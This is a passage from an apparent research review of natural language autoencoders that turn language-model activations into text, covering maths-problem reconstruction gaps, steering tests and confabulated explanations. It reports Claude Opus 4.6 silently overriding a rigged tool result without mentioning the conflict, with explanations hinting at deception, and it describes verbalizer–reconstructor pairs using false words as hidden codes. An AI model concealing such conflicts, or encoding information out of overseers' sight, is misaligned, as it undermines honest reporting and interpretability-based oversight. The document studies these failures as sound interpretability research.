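| Resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

Qwen's explanations were far worse than those of the other two, and Hu and Greenblatt call its NLA "pretty useless" on this dataset.

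One of the best explanations was for a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). Gemma's verbalizer gave the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. Only one wrong answer had an explanation with something like a chain of thought, and that explanation was about as clear. The problem asks how many three-digit numbers have distinct prime digits in increasing order. There are four one-digit primes, so the answer is the number of ways to choose three of them, which is 4. Gemma answered 10, and the explanation describes choosing 3 from 5, which gives 10.

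Such cases are rare, and the problems that Gemma gets wrong are harder on average, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of being wrong. A plausible route to a correct number is also easier to find than one to an incorrect number, whether the verbalizer reads that route from the activation or makes it up. Hu and Greenblatt checked whether the difference arises only because right answers are easier to predict. They looked at the explanations across the full dataset that singled out Gemma's output. About 90% of those before right answers at least hinted at some reasoning, compared with 46% of those before wrong ones, so predictability explains only part of the difference.

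An explanation that singles out the output is also a modest sign that the output is correct. Of the Gemma outputs that the explanations singled out, 54% were correct, compared with 15% of all its outputs. Again, easier problems alone could produce this pattern.

When Gemma was wrong on the easy problems, 24% of the explanations still contained the correct answer, compared with 10% for Llama. The model may have represented the correct answer at the layer the NLAs use, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and switched to another answer in a later layer. A linear classifier predicted the first token of Gemma's output about 80% of the time from the last layer, but from the NLA's layer it did no better than always guessing "1". However, the classifier had little training data, and the explanations from the NLA's layer mention most of Gemma's correct answers, so some information about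 the output must already be available at that layer or be easy to infer from the problem.

Hu and Greenblatt also tried an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about activations, on the newer Qwen3-8B. Given activations from the problem text, the oracle reliably wrote neat solutions that ended in the correct answer, and it did so just as often when the target model had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle was evidently solving the problem itself, and Hu and Greenblatt think the NLAs' verbalizers may do something similar.

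### A check for bias in the grading

The graders knew the model's output and the correct answer, so they might have marked explanations down because the model was wrong. To test this, Hu and Greenblatt had the graders regrade the explanations for wrong answers, but told them that the model had answered correctly. The explanations were the same, so the grades for whether they revealed the correct answer should not have changed.

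The results changed by a small but statistically significant amount. For five problems, the graders now accepted that the explanation singled out the correct answer, where they had previously called it ambiguous. One explanation twice gives 11 as the number of ways to pay a sum. The correct answer is 11, but Gemma answered 19, and the graders had been reluctant to give the explanation full credit for a number that Gemma did not then give as its answer.

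This bias makes the explanations before wrong answers look slightly less informative about the correct answer than they are. It can't explain the differences in how often the output appears, because in more than 98% of cases a plain text search for the number matches the graders' verdict on whether it was mentioned. The grades for reasoning call for more caution because the five graders agreed less about them. Their agreement score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.985 for outputs, 0.71 for coherent reasoning and 0.52 for whether an explanation revealed the cause of a mistake.

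### Looking for the cause of a mistake

Explanations hardly ever showed why an answer was wrong. Of the 763 explanations before Gemma's wrong answers, about 3% contained at least an ambiguous hint of a mistake that might explain the output, and only 2 showed such a mistake with reasonable clarity.

One of the two problems is to find the smallest positive whole number n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63. Gemma answered 561. The explanation describes a search for the smallest composite number that is a pseudoprime and mentions Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a standard test for primes. The smallest of these is 561, so the explanation seems to account for Gemma's exact answer.

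Hu and Greenblatt tested that account by steering, a technique that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had demonstrated on a rhyming couplet. They had replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made related changes throughout an explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation, and then reconstructed an activation from each version. The difference Δ between the edited and the original reconstruction gives a direction in which to push the model:

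h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as intended. Because Δ is a difference between two reconstructions, any displacement that they share cancels out, so a poor reconstruction can still yield a useful direction.

For the 561 answer, Hu and Greenblatt replaced the references to pseudoprimes and Carmichael numbers with a correct description of the problem, and Gemma then answered 6. In the other clear case, steering changed Gemma's preferred first token, but the completed answer was still wrong.

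A control undermines the success with 561 as evidence that the explanation had found the mistake. Hu and Greenblatt picked 65 wrong answers whose explanations contained a possible mistake or an irrelevant idea that they could edit out. Steering with the vector made for the same problem corrected 11 of the 65, while steering with a vector made for a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. The edits seem to have worked mainly by disturbing the activation enough to change the first answer, with their content making little difference.

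The mistake was also easy to guess without the activation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified it from the problem and the wrong output, and Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten explanations it made up from the same information. The verbalizer's explanation may still be true, but neither its content nor the steering result shows that the verbalizer got the mistake from Gemma's activation.

The steering vectors for different problems mostly pointed in different directions, so they provided no evidence of a common "mistake" direction in Gemma's activations. However, the vectors come from the reconstructor, so they would miss any such direction that the explanations don't convey. On Llama, steering on the ten most promising cases sometimes changed the answer but never corrected it. Hu and Greenblatt suggest this may be partly because Llama writes up to three digits as one token, while Gemma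 writes each digit as a separate token.

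## Possible causes of the gap

The GSM8K experiment did not test why activations from wrong answers reconstruct worse, and Kinoshita doesn't argue for a particular cause. At least four causes are possible. Hard problems may produce activations that the NLA handles badly. The model may be less certain of its answer when it is wrong. Explanations of wrong answers may leave out the answer, and including it helps the reconstructor. Some solutions counted as wrong may be malformed, so that the software took the activation from the wrong place.

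The first three possible causes come from remarks about other results, and applying them to the gap is an inference. A commenter on Hu and Greenblatt's study suggested that Qwen's reconstructions were poor there because of difficulty. Kinoshita suggested that explanations of wrong answers vary more in length because of uncertainty, and also found that sentences important for producing the answer have lower errors. The idea of malformed solutions is entirely an inference, prompted by details missing from the documentation.

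### Hard problems as unfamiliar input

Neural networks usually have larger errors on inputs unlike their training data. The Qwen NLA learned from web text and chatbot conversations, and a difficult maths problem may put the target model into states that were rare in both. Difficulty would then cause both the wrong answer and the high reconstruction error, without either causing the other.

If problem difficulty explains the gap, Qwen's activations should reconstruct as badly on hard problems it solves as on hard problems it gets wrong. Among correct answers, reconstruction error should also rise with difficulty, as measured, for example, by the number of steps in the reference solution.

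The best evidence for this idea is that the same NLA did worse than a constant at reconstructing activations on Hu and Greenblatt's competition problems, largely because of a displacement shared by all the reconstructions. Maths prompts do seem to be unfamiliar to it. But a displacement common to every problem can't by itself separate right answers from wrong ones, and the NLA also did worse than the constant on most of the easy problems that Qwen solved.

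It is also doubtful that problem difficulty still matters at the border token. The model has finished its working by then, and the last few tokens probably state a total in much the same way whether the problem was hard or easy, so the activations may not differ much either. The broken explanations are also hard to attribute to difficulty, because Qwen must have solved some hard problems correctly, and none of those produced emoji or forum posts.

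Blasi Núñez and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how well NLAs cope with unfamiliar activations. They applied the four released NLAs to finetuned versions of the target models, whose activations differ from those the NLAs learned from. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model, Llama 70B, so Qwen's NLA seems to tolerate modest departures. To measure the departure, they divided the squared distance between the finetuned and the original activation by the typical spread of the original model's activations:

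shift = ‖h_finetuned − h_original‖² / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A shift of 1 means finetuning moved the activation about as far as ordinary prompts differ from one another. A similar measure would work for maths problems if h_original were replaced with the average activation from the NLA's training data. If unfamiliarity causes the gap, right and wrong answers whose activations are equally far from that average should have about the same reconstruction error.

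A better test is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Kinoshita's data contain only one solution per problem, so every comparison between right and wrong answers is also a comparison between different problems. Instead, Qwen could attempt each problem many times with random sampling. For every problem with both right and wrong attempts, one would then calculate

D = (mean error of wrong attempts) − (mean error of right attempts)

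and average D over the problems. All attempts at a problem start from the same text, so the average should be near zero if the difficulty of the problem is the only cause. If it stays near 0.376, the difference in mean squared error on GSM8K, difficulty contributes little.

The number of usable problems depends on how often Qwen succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability p, then n attempts include both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 20 attempts, that is 88% when p is 0.9 but only 18% when p is 0.99, so the test would rely mostly on problems of moderate difficulty. A few hundred usable problems should be plenty. If D had a standard deviation of 0.5 across 200 problems, which is probably an overestimate, the standard error of its average would be 0.035, about a tenth of the gap.

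Resampling can't rule out every form of unfamiliarity, because wrong attempts may also contain unusual text. A stricter test would change one number in an early step of a correct solution and have Qwen continue from there. When the error carries through to the answer, the two solutions should have nearly the same wording and differ mainly in their numbers. If the gap remained, it would have to come from something more closely tied to the wrong answer itself.

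### Uncertainty about the answer

A model that has not converged on an answer may represent several candidates at once, and that mixed state seems harder to put into words. Whether it would also have a higher reconstruction error depends on how the best possible reconstructor handles such states.

Suppose that many different activations h lead to the same explanation z. The reconstructor receives only z, so it has to return one vector r for all of them. Let μ be the average of these activations. Then, for any choice of r,

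average of ‖h − r‖² = average of ‖h − μ‖² + ‖μ − r‖²

The cross term, 2(h − μ)·(μ − r), drops out because h − μ averages to zero. Only the last term depends on r, and it is smallest when r = μ. The best reconstructor under squared error therefore returns the mean of h given z, and its error is the variance of h given z. Every h has length 1, so this variance equals 1 − ‖μ‖². Rescaling the reconstruction to length 1, as the NLA's score does, changes the minimum error to 2(1 − ‖μ‖). Either way, the error is zero only if all activations that share an explanation are identical.

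*Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026), a paper on training language models to give more varied responses, notes that under both squared error and cosine loss, regression collapses to the conditional mean, which is the average of the possible targets for a given input. This average can be unlike any real target. In a toy experiment in *From Feed-Forward to Flow* (2026), the true points lie in clusters around a circle. When the input leaves several clusters possible, an ordinary regression model puts most of its predictions inside the circle, far from all the clusters.

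Suppose Qwen's activation is a when it is about to output 4 and b when it is about to output 5, and the cosine between a and b is 0.8. If the explanation is only "a number follows", and the two cases are equally common, then μ is halfway between a and b. Its length is √((1 + 0.8)/2) = 0.949, so the error is 2(1 − 0.949), or about 0.10. An explanation that named the number would remove this error.

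But in this example the model always assigns all its probability to one answer, and the error comes entirely from the vagueness of the text. Suppose instead that the model assigns equal probability to 4 and 5, and that its activation is a + b, rescaled to length 1. This is still a single vector, and the explanation "4 or 5, equally likely" could convey it with no error. The vague explanation could too, because the average of a and b points in the same direction. An explanation that named only 4 would bring the error back to 0.10.

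Uncertainty in the model doesn't necessarily raise the reconstruction error, and in some cases an undecided state is the easiest to reconstruct. Uncertainty can explain the gap only if undecided states are also more varied than decided ones and a short explanation can't convey that variety. An undecided state might, for instance, contain three candidates with unequal weights, or parts of two different calculations. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

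The gap also seems too large for this explanation. For confusion between two equally likely answers to add 0.376 to the error, the cosine between a and b would have to be about 0.32, an angle of 71 degrees. Hu and Greenblatt's soup problems suggest that activations that differ only because of one number are much closer together than that.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which two answers competed. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a code tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. They traced the internal features that influenced this answer and found that both numbers contributed, but that the 491 the model had worked out beforehand contributed more. At the token where the model gave its answer, the NLA's explanations mentioned deception and something being incorrect. A large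 NLA can therefore describe this kind of conflict at least some of the time.

On GSM8K, the model has less reason to be uncertain about its answer, because the working usually contains the answer before the border token and the model only has to copy it, even if it is wrong. At the answer token, the first digit is already fixed, and most of the uncertainty should be gone. Yet *NLA Thought Anchors* reports a more noticeable difference between right and wrong answers there. If uncertainty about the final number caused the gap, we would expect the difference to be less noticeable.

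We also can't infer the model's uncertainty from the explanations. In the fabric problem on the dataset card, Qwen had already written the correct answer, 3, but the verbalizer still gave 4, 5, 8, 10 and 16 as possible answers across its explanations.

Confident mistakes would provide the clearest test of whether uncertainty causes the gap. If it does, activations from confident wrong answers should be reconstructed about as well as those from confident right answers. Nobody has published that comparison for an NLA, but Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the same groups with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*. An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, and researchers can check which features are more active in one group than in another.

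Patel and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of the MMLU test set, using half to find features and half to validate them. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

which is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and largest when all four are equally likely. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and they set the middle half aside. They then looked for features that were more active in confident wrong answers than in confident right ones, and for features that were more active in uncertain right answers than in confident right ones.

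In Llama, 700 features responded only to uncertainty, 255 only to incorrectness and 102 to both. The strongest uncertainty features differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations, but no incorrectness feature differed by as much as 0.8. A classifier that used only the incorrectness features predicted whether an answer was right at close to chance. One that used three of the features responding to both, all from layer 18, had an AUROC of 0.787, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Output entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.805.

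In these two models, most of the information the features carried about mistakes also indicated uncertainty, and confident mistakes had features similar to those of confident correct answers. If the same is true of Qwen on GSM8K, and if reconstruction error depends on the kinds of information that SAE features capture, the gap should largely disappear among confident answers.

Both conditions could fail. The MMLU models answered without writing out any reasoning, so their uncertainty was about an answer they had not yet chosen. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and their incorrectness category is unstable. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label, and most of the others moved to the mixed category. SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and what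 they leave out could still affect an NLA.

Repeating the comparison on GSM8K would need a suitable measure of confidence. Qwen's probabilities at the border token are easy to record, but they will probably be close to 1 for almost every solution, because the model is copying. Agreement between repeated attempts would be more useful. If 15 of 20 attempts at a problem end in the same wrong number, that counts as a confident mistake, and one could compare its reconstruction error with that of right answers reached in 15 of 20 attempts.

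### Whether the explanation names the answer

Kinoshita found that explanations contain the model's answer more often when it is right, and that removing the answer raises the reconstruction error. Taken together, these findings would produce a gap even if the activations from right and wrong answers were equally easy to reconstruct in every other way. The size of the effect would be

contribution = (gain in cosine from naming the answer) × (share naming it when right − share naming it when wrong)

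The fabric problem allows a rough check of whether naming the answer could explain the gap. Kinoshita scored single sentences, and eight of the 22 sentences for this problem contain the answer. If explanations of right answers all had this share of sentences containing the answer, and explanations of wrong answers had none, the shares would differ by 36 percentage points. Naming the answer would then have to raise a sentence's cosine by 0.52 to account for the whole gap of 0.188.

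Nothing in the sample comes close to that. The cosines of all 22 sentences lie between 0.58 and 0.86, and sentences that name the answer scored only 0.013 higher than comparable ones that don't. These measurements come from the answer token. Naming the answer may help more at the border token, but it would have to help about forty times as much.

Results from training also suggest that details of the calculation matter little for reconstruction. When Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs on problems from the MATH benchmark, a judge checked whether each explanation mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. These mentions became more common over the first 100 rounds of training, then declined until training ended at round 500, although the reconstructions kept improving. One reason they suggest is that the verbalizer replaces this information with something more useful for reconstructing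 the activation. They measured techniques rather than final answers, but the same training would do little to keep a number in the explanation unless it improved the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from explanations and found that removing true claims raised the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, although the trend was noisy. Explanations of right answers might therefore reconstruct better because they contain more true claims, but a claim can be true of the text even if the answer is wrong. If Qwen calculates 19 when the correct answer is 11, an explanation that gives 19 as the answer describes Qwen's state accurately, and there is no obvious reason why naming 19 should help the reconstructor less than naming 11.

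This explanation is incomplete because it doesn't account for why the verbalizer would omit wrong answers more often. Difficulty, uncertainty or a fault in the data could be the cause. Kinoshita's deletion experiment only partly fits the explanation. Removing the answer did more harm in the correct-answer group at the border token, as expected, but it did equal harm in both groups at the answer token, where the groups seem to differ more.

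Deleting a number leaves a gap in the sentence, which may disturb the reconstructor in itself. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a cleaner method, which is to flip a claim and record how much the reconstruction score drops. The score is

(cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the floor is the cosine expected by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. For the maths problems, flipping would mean replacing the answer with another number of the same length.

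The gap may arise because some explanations don't state the answer. To test this, one could add the same sentence to every explanation, stating the number that Qwen gave, and measure both groups again. If the gap closes, the missing answers were responsible. Kinoshita's deletion run is the reverse test, since it left neither group's explanations with the answer. The post reports how much the errors rose, but not the gap that remained between the groups, which is the part that naming the answer can't explain.

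### Malformed solutions and misplaced activations

Both of Kinoshita's measuring positions depend on the "####" marker. Neither the post nor the dataset card says what the software does if a solution doesn't contain one. The answer-token data cover all 1,319 test problems, so either Qwen wrote the marker every time or the software sometimes took the activation from another position.

A chat model could easily fail to write the "####" marker before its answer. Qwen might put the answer in a box instead, as chat models often do for maths, and several of the sample explanations mention "boxed" as a likely continuation. It might also repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Or it might use "####" to start a minor heading, as in Markdown, the formatting language that chatbots commonly use. A program that looks for the first "####" could then mistake the step number in an early heading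 for the answer.

In each case, a program that reads the answer after the marker would probably count the solution as wrong, even if the maths was right. It might also take the activation from the wrong token without raising an error. In Python, for example, a failed text search can return −1, and position −1 in a list is its last item. A single formatting fault could therefore produce both the "wrong" label and an unusual activation.

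Nearly all the solutions marked right must be well formed, because the program has to find the correct number where it expects it. Malformed solutions would therefore contaminate only the group marked wrong, which would widen the gap. Ordinary labelling errors make the gap smaller. For example, if the program marks "1,200" as wrong because the reference solution has "1200", it adds a normal activation to the group marked wrong.

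It wouldn't take many malformed solutions to produce the whole gap. Suppose that sentences from malformed cases have an average cosine of 0.1 and that all other sentences have 0.604, the average for right answers. If a share q of the sentences in the wrong group is malformed, the group's average is

0.604 − q × (0.604 − 0.1)

This equals the observed 0.416 when q is 0.188 / 0.504, or 37%. A 90% success rate would mean Qwen got about 132 problems wrong. If all explanations also had the same number of sentences, that 37% would be 49 problems, or 3.7% of the test set.

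Even fewer malformed cases would be needed if their explanations were longer, because the published averages seem to count every sentence equally. If they had twice as many sentences per explanation, 23% of the wrong answers would be enough, or about 30 problems. But if the cosine were 0.3 instead of 0.1, 62% of the sentences in the wrong group would have to be malformed, which is much harder to believe.

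Ordinary differences in explanation length matter far less. Kinoshita's explanations average 3.3 sentences at the border token and 3.1 at the answer token. In the fabric problem, later sentences average a cosine about 0.19 higher than opening ones, so cutting an explanation from three sentences to two would lower its average by only about 0.03. Sentence-level scoring could explain much of the gap only if it gave extra weight to explanations that were already very bad.

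Of the four ideas, only this one directly predicts that broken explanations will appear just among wrong answers. A solution stuck in a loop could well lead to a repetitive explanation. The other kinds of broken explanation are harder to account for. An activation from the wrong place in a maths solution should still lead to an explanation about maths, so the emoji and the encyclopedia text suggest a vector with hardly any mathematical content, possibly from a padding token, which software adds to make texts in a batch equally long.

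Malformed solutions are only a possible cause of the gap, since no count of them has been published and there may be none. This is also the easiest possible cause to check. One would read the wrong solutions, remove those without a proper marker and recalculate the means, scoring complete explanations and weighting every problem equally. Even without the solutions, a histogram of the average cosine for each wrongly answered problem would help. Malformed solutions should produce two clusters, one near 0.6 and the other far below it, whereas a general effect of being wrong should shift the whole distribution.

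### How the causes could combine

Several of these causes could operate together, and problem difficulty could contribute to the others. A hard problem may make the model less certain, which may lead the verbalizer to omit the answer. A hard problem may also lead to a longer solution, with more opportunities to loop or reach the length limit.

Malformed solutions, however, leave less of the gap for the other causes to explain. At a cosine of 0.1, malformed sentences account for about 0.05 of the 0.188 gap for every 10% of the wrong group they make up. They would also distort the other tests. Malformed attempts all fall in the wrong group, so they would produce a gap even between attempts at the same problem, which would seem to rule out difficulty. They would also produce a gap among confident answers, which would seem to rule out uncertainty. It therefore makes sense to remove them before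 testing the other causes.

Formatting faults probably don't explain the whole difference between right and wrong answers. Hu and Greenblatt's models had to give only the answer, so there was no marker to miss, and the explanations still mentioned the output much less often when it was wrong. That finding is about the text, not the reconstruction error, but it comes from two larger models and a different set of problems. The deletion experiment also fits poorly with heavy contamination. Broken explanations are unlikely to contain an answer to delete, so they should have reduced the average effect of deletion for wrong answers at both positions, but there was no reduction at the answer token. This objection doesn't hold if Kinoshita averaged only over explanations that contained the answer, which the post doesn't specify.

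## What a low reconstruction error does not show

A wrong answer, a false explanation and a poor reconstruction can each occur without the others. A false claim in an explanation is called a confabulation.

| Failure | What one compares | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The model's answer with the correct answer | The correct answer |
| Confabulation | A claim in the explanation with the text or state it describes | The text, or independent evidence about the model's computation |
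| Poor reconstruction | The rebuilt activation with the original | The activation and the reconstructor |

Qwen correctly answered the GSM8K problem about bolts of fabric, but the verbalizer described boxes and geometric shapes. Conversely, when Gemma answered the problem about prime digits incorrectly, the explanation described choosing 3 from 5, which may be an accurate account of Gemma's mistake.

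Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A text could do that without describing the activation's content, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing what is in it. They contrast this with intervention tests. In earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers traced how the model found the capital of the state containing Dallas, and a feature for Texas seemed to be an intermediate step. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered Sacramento. A different answer would have been evidence against the Texas feature being an intermediate step. An NLA has no such independent check, because the reconstructor, which scores the explanations, was trained on the verbalizer's text.

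### How little one false claim changes the error

Denamganaï measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 chatbot conversations. For each activation, the reconstructor turned several candidate explanations into vectors, and the candidate whose vector was closest to the original activation was selected.

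An activation's own explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model change one claim in the explanation and leave the rest unchanged. For example, one explanation made nine claims about a conversation, including that it concerned trademark compliance, and the edit replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original explanation won only 60% of comparisons against these edited versions. With 35 usable conversations, the 95% interval is 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

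The angles explain why. The reconstruction from an original explanation misses the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves that reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees. If the movement pointed directly away from the activation, the error would grow by the full 1.6 degrees, but on average it lies at 87.8 degrees to the existing error, which is almost a right angle. For an exact right angle and such small angles, Pythagoras gives a good approximation:

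new error ≈ √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The increase is 0.06 degrees, which matches what Denamganaï measured for the false edits. Substituting an explanation of a different activation adds 23.86 degrees. The squared error is about 0.146 for both the original explanation and the false edit, and about 0.61 for the unrelated explanation.

A near-right angle is unsurprising in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. To change the error much, an edit would have to move the reconstruction directly toward or away from the activation, and the training does not ensure that false edits do this.

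Lightly paraphrasing an explanation without changing its meaning increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as introducing a false claim did. A small difference in error between two explanations is therefore more likely to come from their wording than from whether they are true.

The 60% figure relies on Denamganaï's assumption that the original explanations are true, but most of their claims may not be. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check explanations from the released Qwen NLA against the source text, and 92.6% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. Many edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, which would pull the result towards 50% even if the reconstructor did respond to truth. The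 small angles don't depend on this assumption, because they show how little the error changes when a claim is edited, whether or not the original claim was true.

The 12-degree gap at the border token on GSM8K is 200 times the effect of one false claim and about half the effect of substituting an explanation of a different subject. The ratio is only a rough guide because Kinoshita scored single sentences, where one wrong word has a larger effect. Still, a gap that large is hard to attribute to explanations that get a detail wrong, and it fits better with explanations that miss the subject altogether, like the emoji and encyclopedia passages that Kinoshita found only among wrong answers.

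### Which words the reconstruction depends on

Hiskias Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a larger audit of the same kind. Dingeto flipped 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in the released Qwen NLA's explanations of web text. The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on average, where 1 is perfect, and only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05.

That share is a lower bound because the test often misses information that is present. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89% of the score and masking their function words preserved 85%, but masking their content words preserved only 4%. The score depends on the general subject, which many words convey together, so no single fact matters much. The soup problem gave a similar result for numbers.

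Accurate text can also produce a high reconstruction error. When Dingeto gave the reconstructor the source text itself instead of an explanation, the score was only 0.27, because the reconstructor had learned to use explanations written in a particular style. A high error can therefore result from the input's unfamiliar form alone.

In a toy setting, false words in an explanation can improve the reconstruction. Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template, so the true content of every story was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer's explanation placed her at a market with a mirror, yet it scored 0.94, and changing "mirror" to another object lowered the score by 0.11. The verbalizer and reconstructor were apparently using "mirror" as a code for something else in the activation.

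Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. A reconstructor trained separately, without the pair's output, mostly ignored the codes but still responded to true claims. The released Qwen NLA shows little sign of such codes. When Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite the NLA's explanations, the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2% of the way to that of an unrelated explanation, though 5% of rewrites moved it more than a quarter of the way.

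### An NLA that starts from false statements

Changing one claim at a time does not show whether an NLA could reconstruct activations well if nearly all its claims were false. Zhang and Turner (2026) trained an NLA to test this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* They told Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. For example, for an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages and that the workshop required silk and glue.

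After this warm start, the FVE was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a control NLA that started from ordinary summaries. Reinforcement learning then closed almost all of the gap.

| Starting summaries | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | True claims after warm start | True claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

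Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text. They avoid the word "true" because nobody knows what the model was computing. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims for 1,000 texts outside the training data and rated 99.3% of the second NLA's claims implausible. That NLA still reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the control. The control's claims also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

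Training removes text that is useless for reconstruction. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The statement disappeared within 100 rounds, probably because explanations are limited to 150 tokens and a sentence that never changes conveys nothing about a particular activation. A false statement can survive if it varies consistently with the activation.

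Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false explanations can still produce good reconstructions. The falsehoods may relate to the text in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn to use, or a few true details may account for most of the score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write only falsehoods. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

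If the last token matters this much on maths problems too, an explanation could achieve a low error at the border token by mentioning little more than the "####" marker, which is the same whether the answer after it is right or wrong. At the answer token, the explanation would have to include the first digit that the model wrote, which is equally easy whether that digit is right or wrong.

This was one small model with a fifth of the usual training documents, so larger NLAs may behave differently. Zhang and Turner note that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 has an FVE of 0.61, lower than theirs, but makes many more true claims. About 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details are accurate. The comparison is rough because the judges and texts differ, but it does not support the idea that an NLA with a higher FVE makes more true claims.

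### Confabulation during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had anticipated some of these problems, but they also found that training makes explanations more informative. They tested NLAs for three Claude models on tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's traits from the conversation. A grader given only the explanations did better as FVE rose, though some of the gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all these tasks, so the results track progress in training and don't show that NLAs have a unique advantage.

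Informative explanations can still contain many false claims. In the same study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the writing got worse. Claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading explanations for their themes and checking important findings by other methods.

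Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and measured usefulness and truth separately. To measure usefulness, they asked a language model a question about the source text and gave it either the right explanation or one for a very similar text with a different answer. The source might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and the similar text "Bob lent Alice a book". After the warm start, the right explanation made the correct answer roughly two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did. Within a few hundred rounds of training, it made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as probable, depending on the model.

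Over the same period, their confabulation index rose with FVE. The correlation was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.90 for Apertus 8B. The index is

I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

where R is the share of claims that lack support in the source text or contradict it, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and time 0 is the end of the warm start.

Despite the index's name, most of its rise came from worse writing. The share of unsupported claims was already high and grew by at most 11 percentage points. Writing defects increased by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation and ended at around 1.5, so they must have roughly doubled or more. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the Claude NLAs, whose writing also got worse while their rate of false claims stayed flat. The correlations also don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities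 that rise during training will correlate.

One of the Qwen explanations shows that a text can be both useful and false. According to the source, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the passage gives a person's real name, but suggests "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could use the explanation to answer many questions about the passage, but not to find the man's real name.

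### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. The lowest possible error depends only on the average of the activations that share an explanation, so an explanation gets no extra reward for narrowing down the possibilities if that average stays the same.

One example has four equally likely activations, pointing right, left, up and down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down. But right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the lowest possible error is 2 with or without the explanation.

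Flow-NLA, their alternative, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation:

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here h is the activation after a fixed rescaling of its coordinates, ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of each goes into x. The reconstructor must separate the activation from the noise in x. Suppose the activation points right, but the noisy copy points halfway between right and up. Without the explanation, the best estimate lies somewhere between the two. If the explanation includes the word "horizontal", that rules out up, so the estimate moves towards the true direction and the error falls.

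The verbalizer's reward adds up this error over many noise levels:

R = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ, with λ = log(a²/b²) running from −8 to 8

where ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. In the example, "horizontal" earns about log 2, or 0.69, more than an explanation with no information, which is the value of halving the number of possibilities.

| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects, standard NLA | Writing defects, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
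|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 77.5% | 78.4% |

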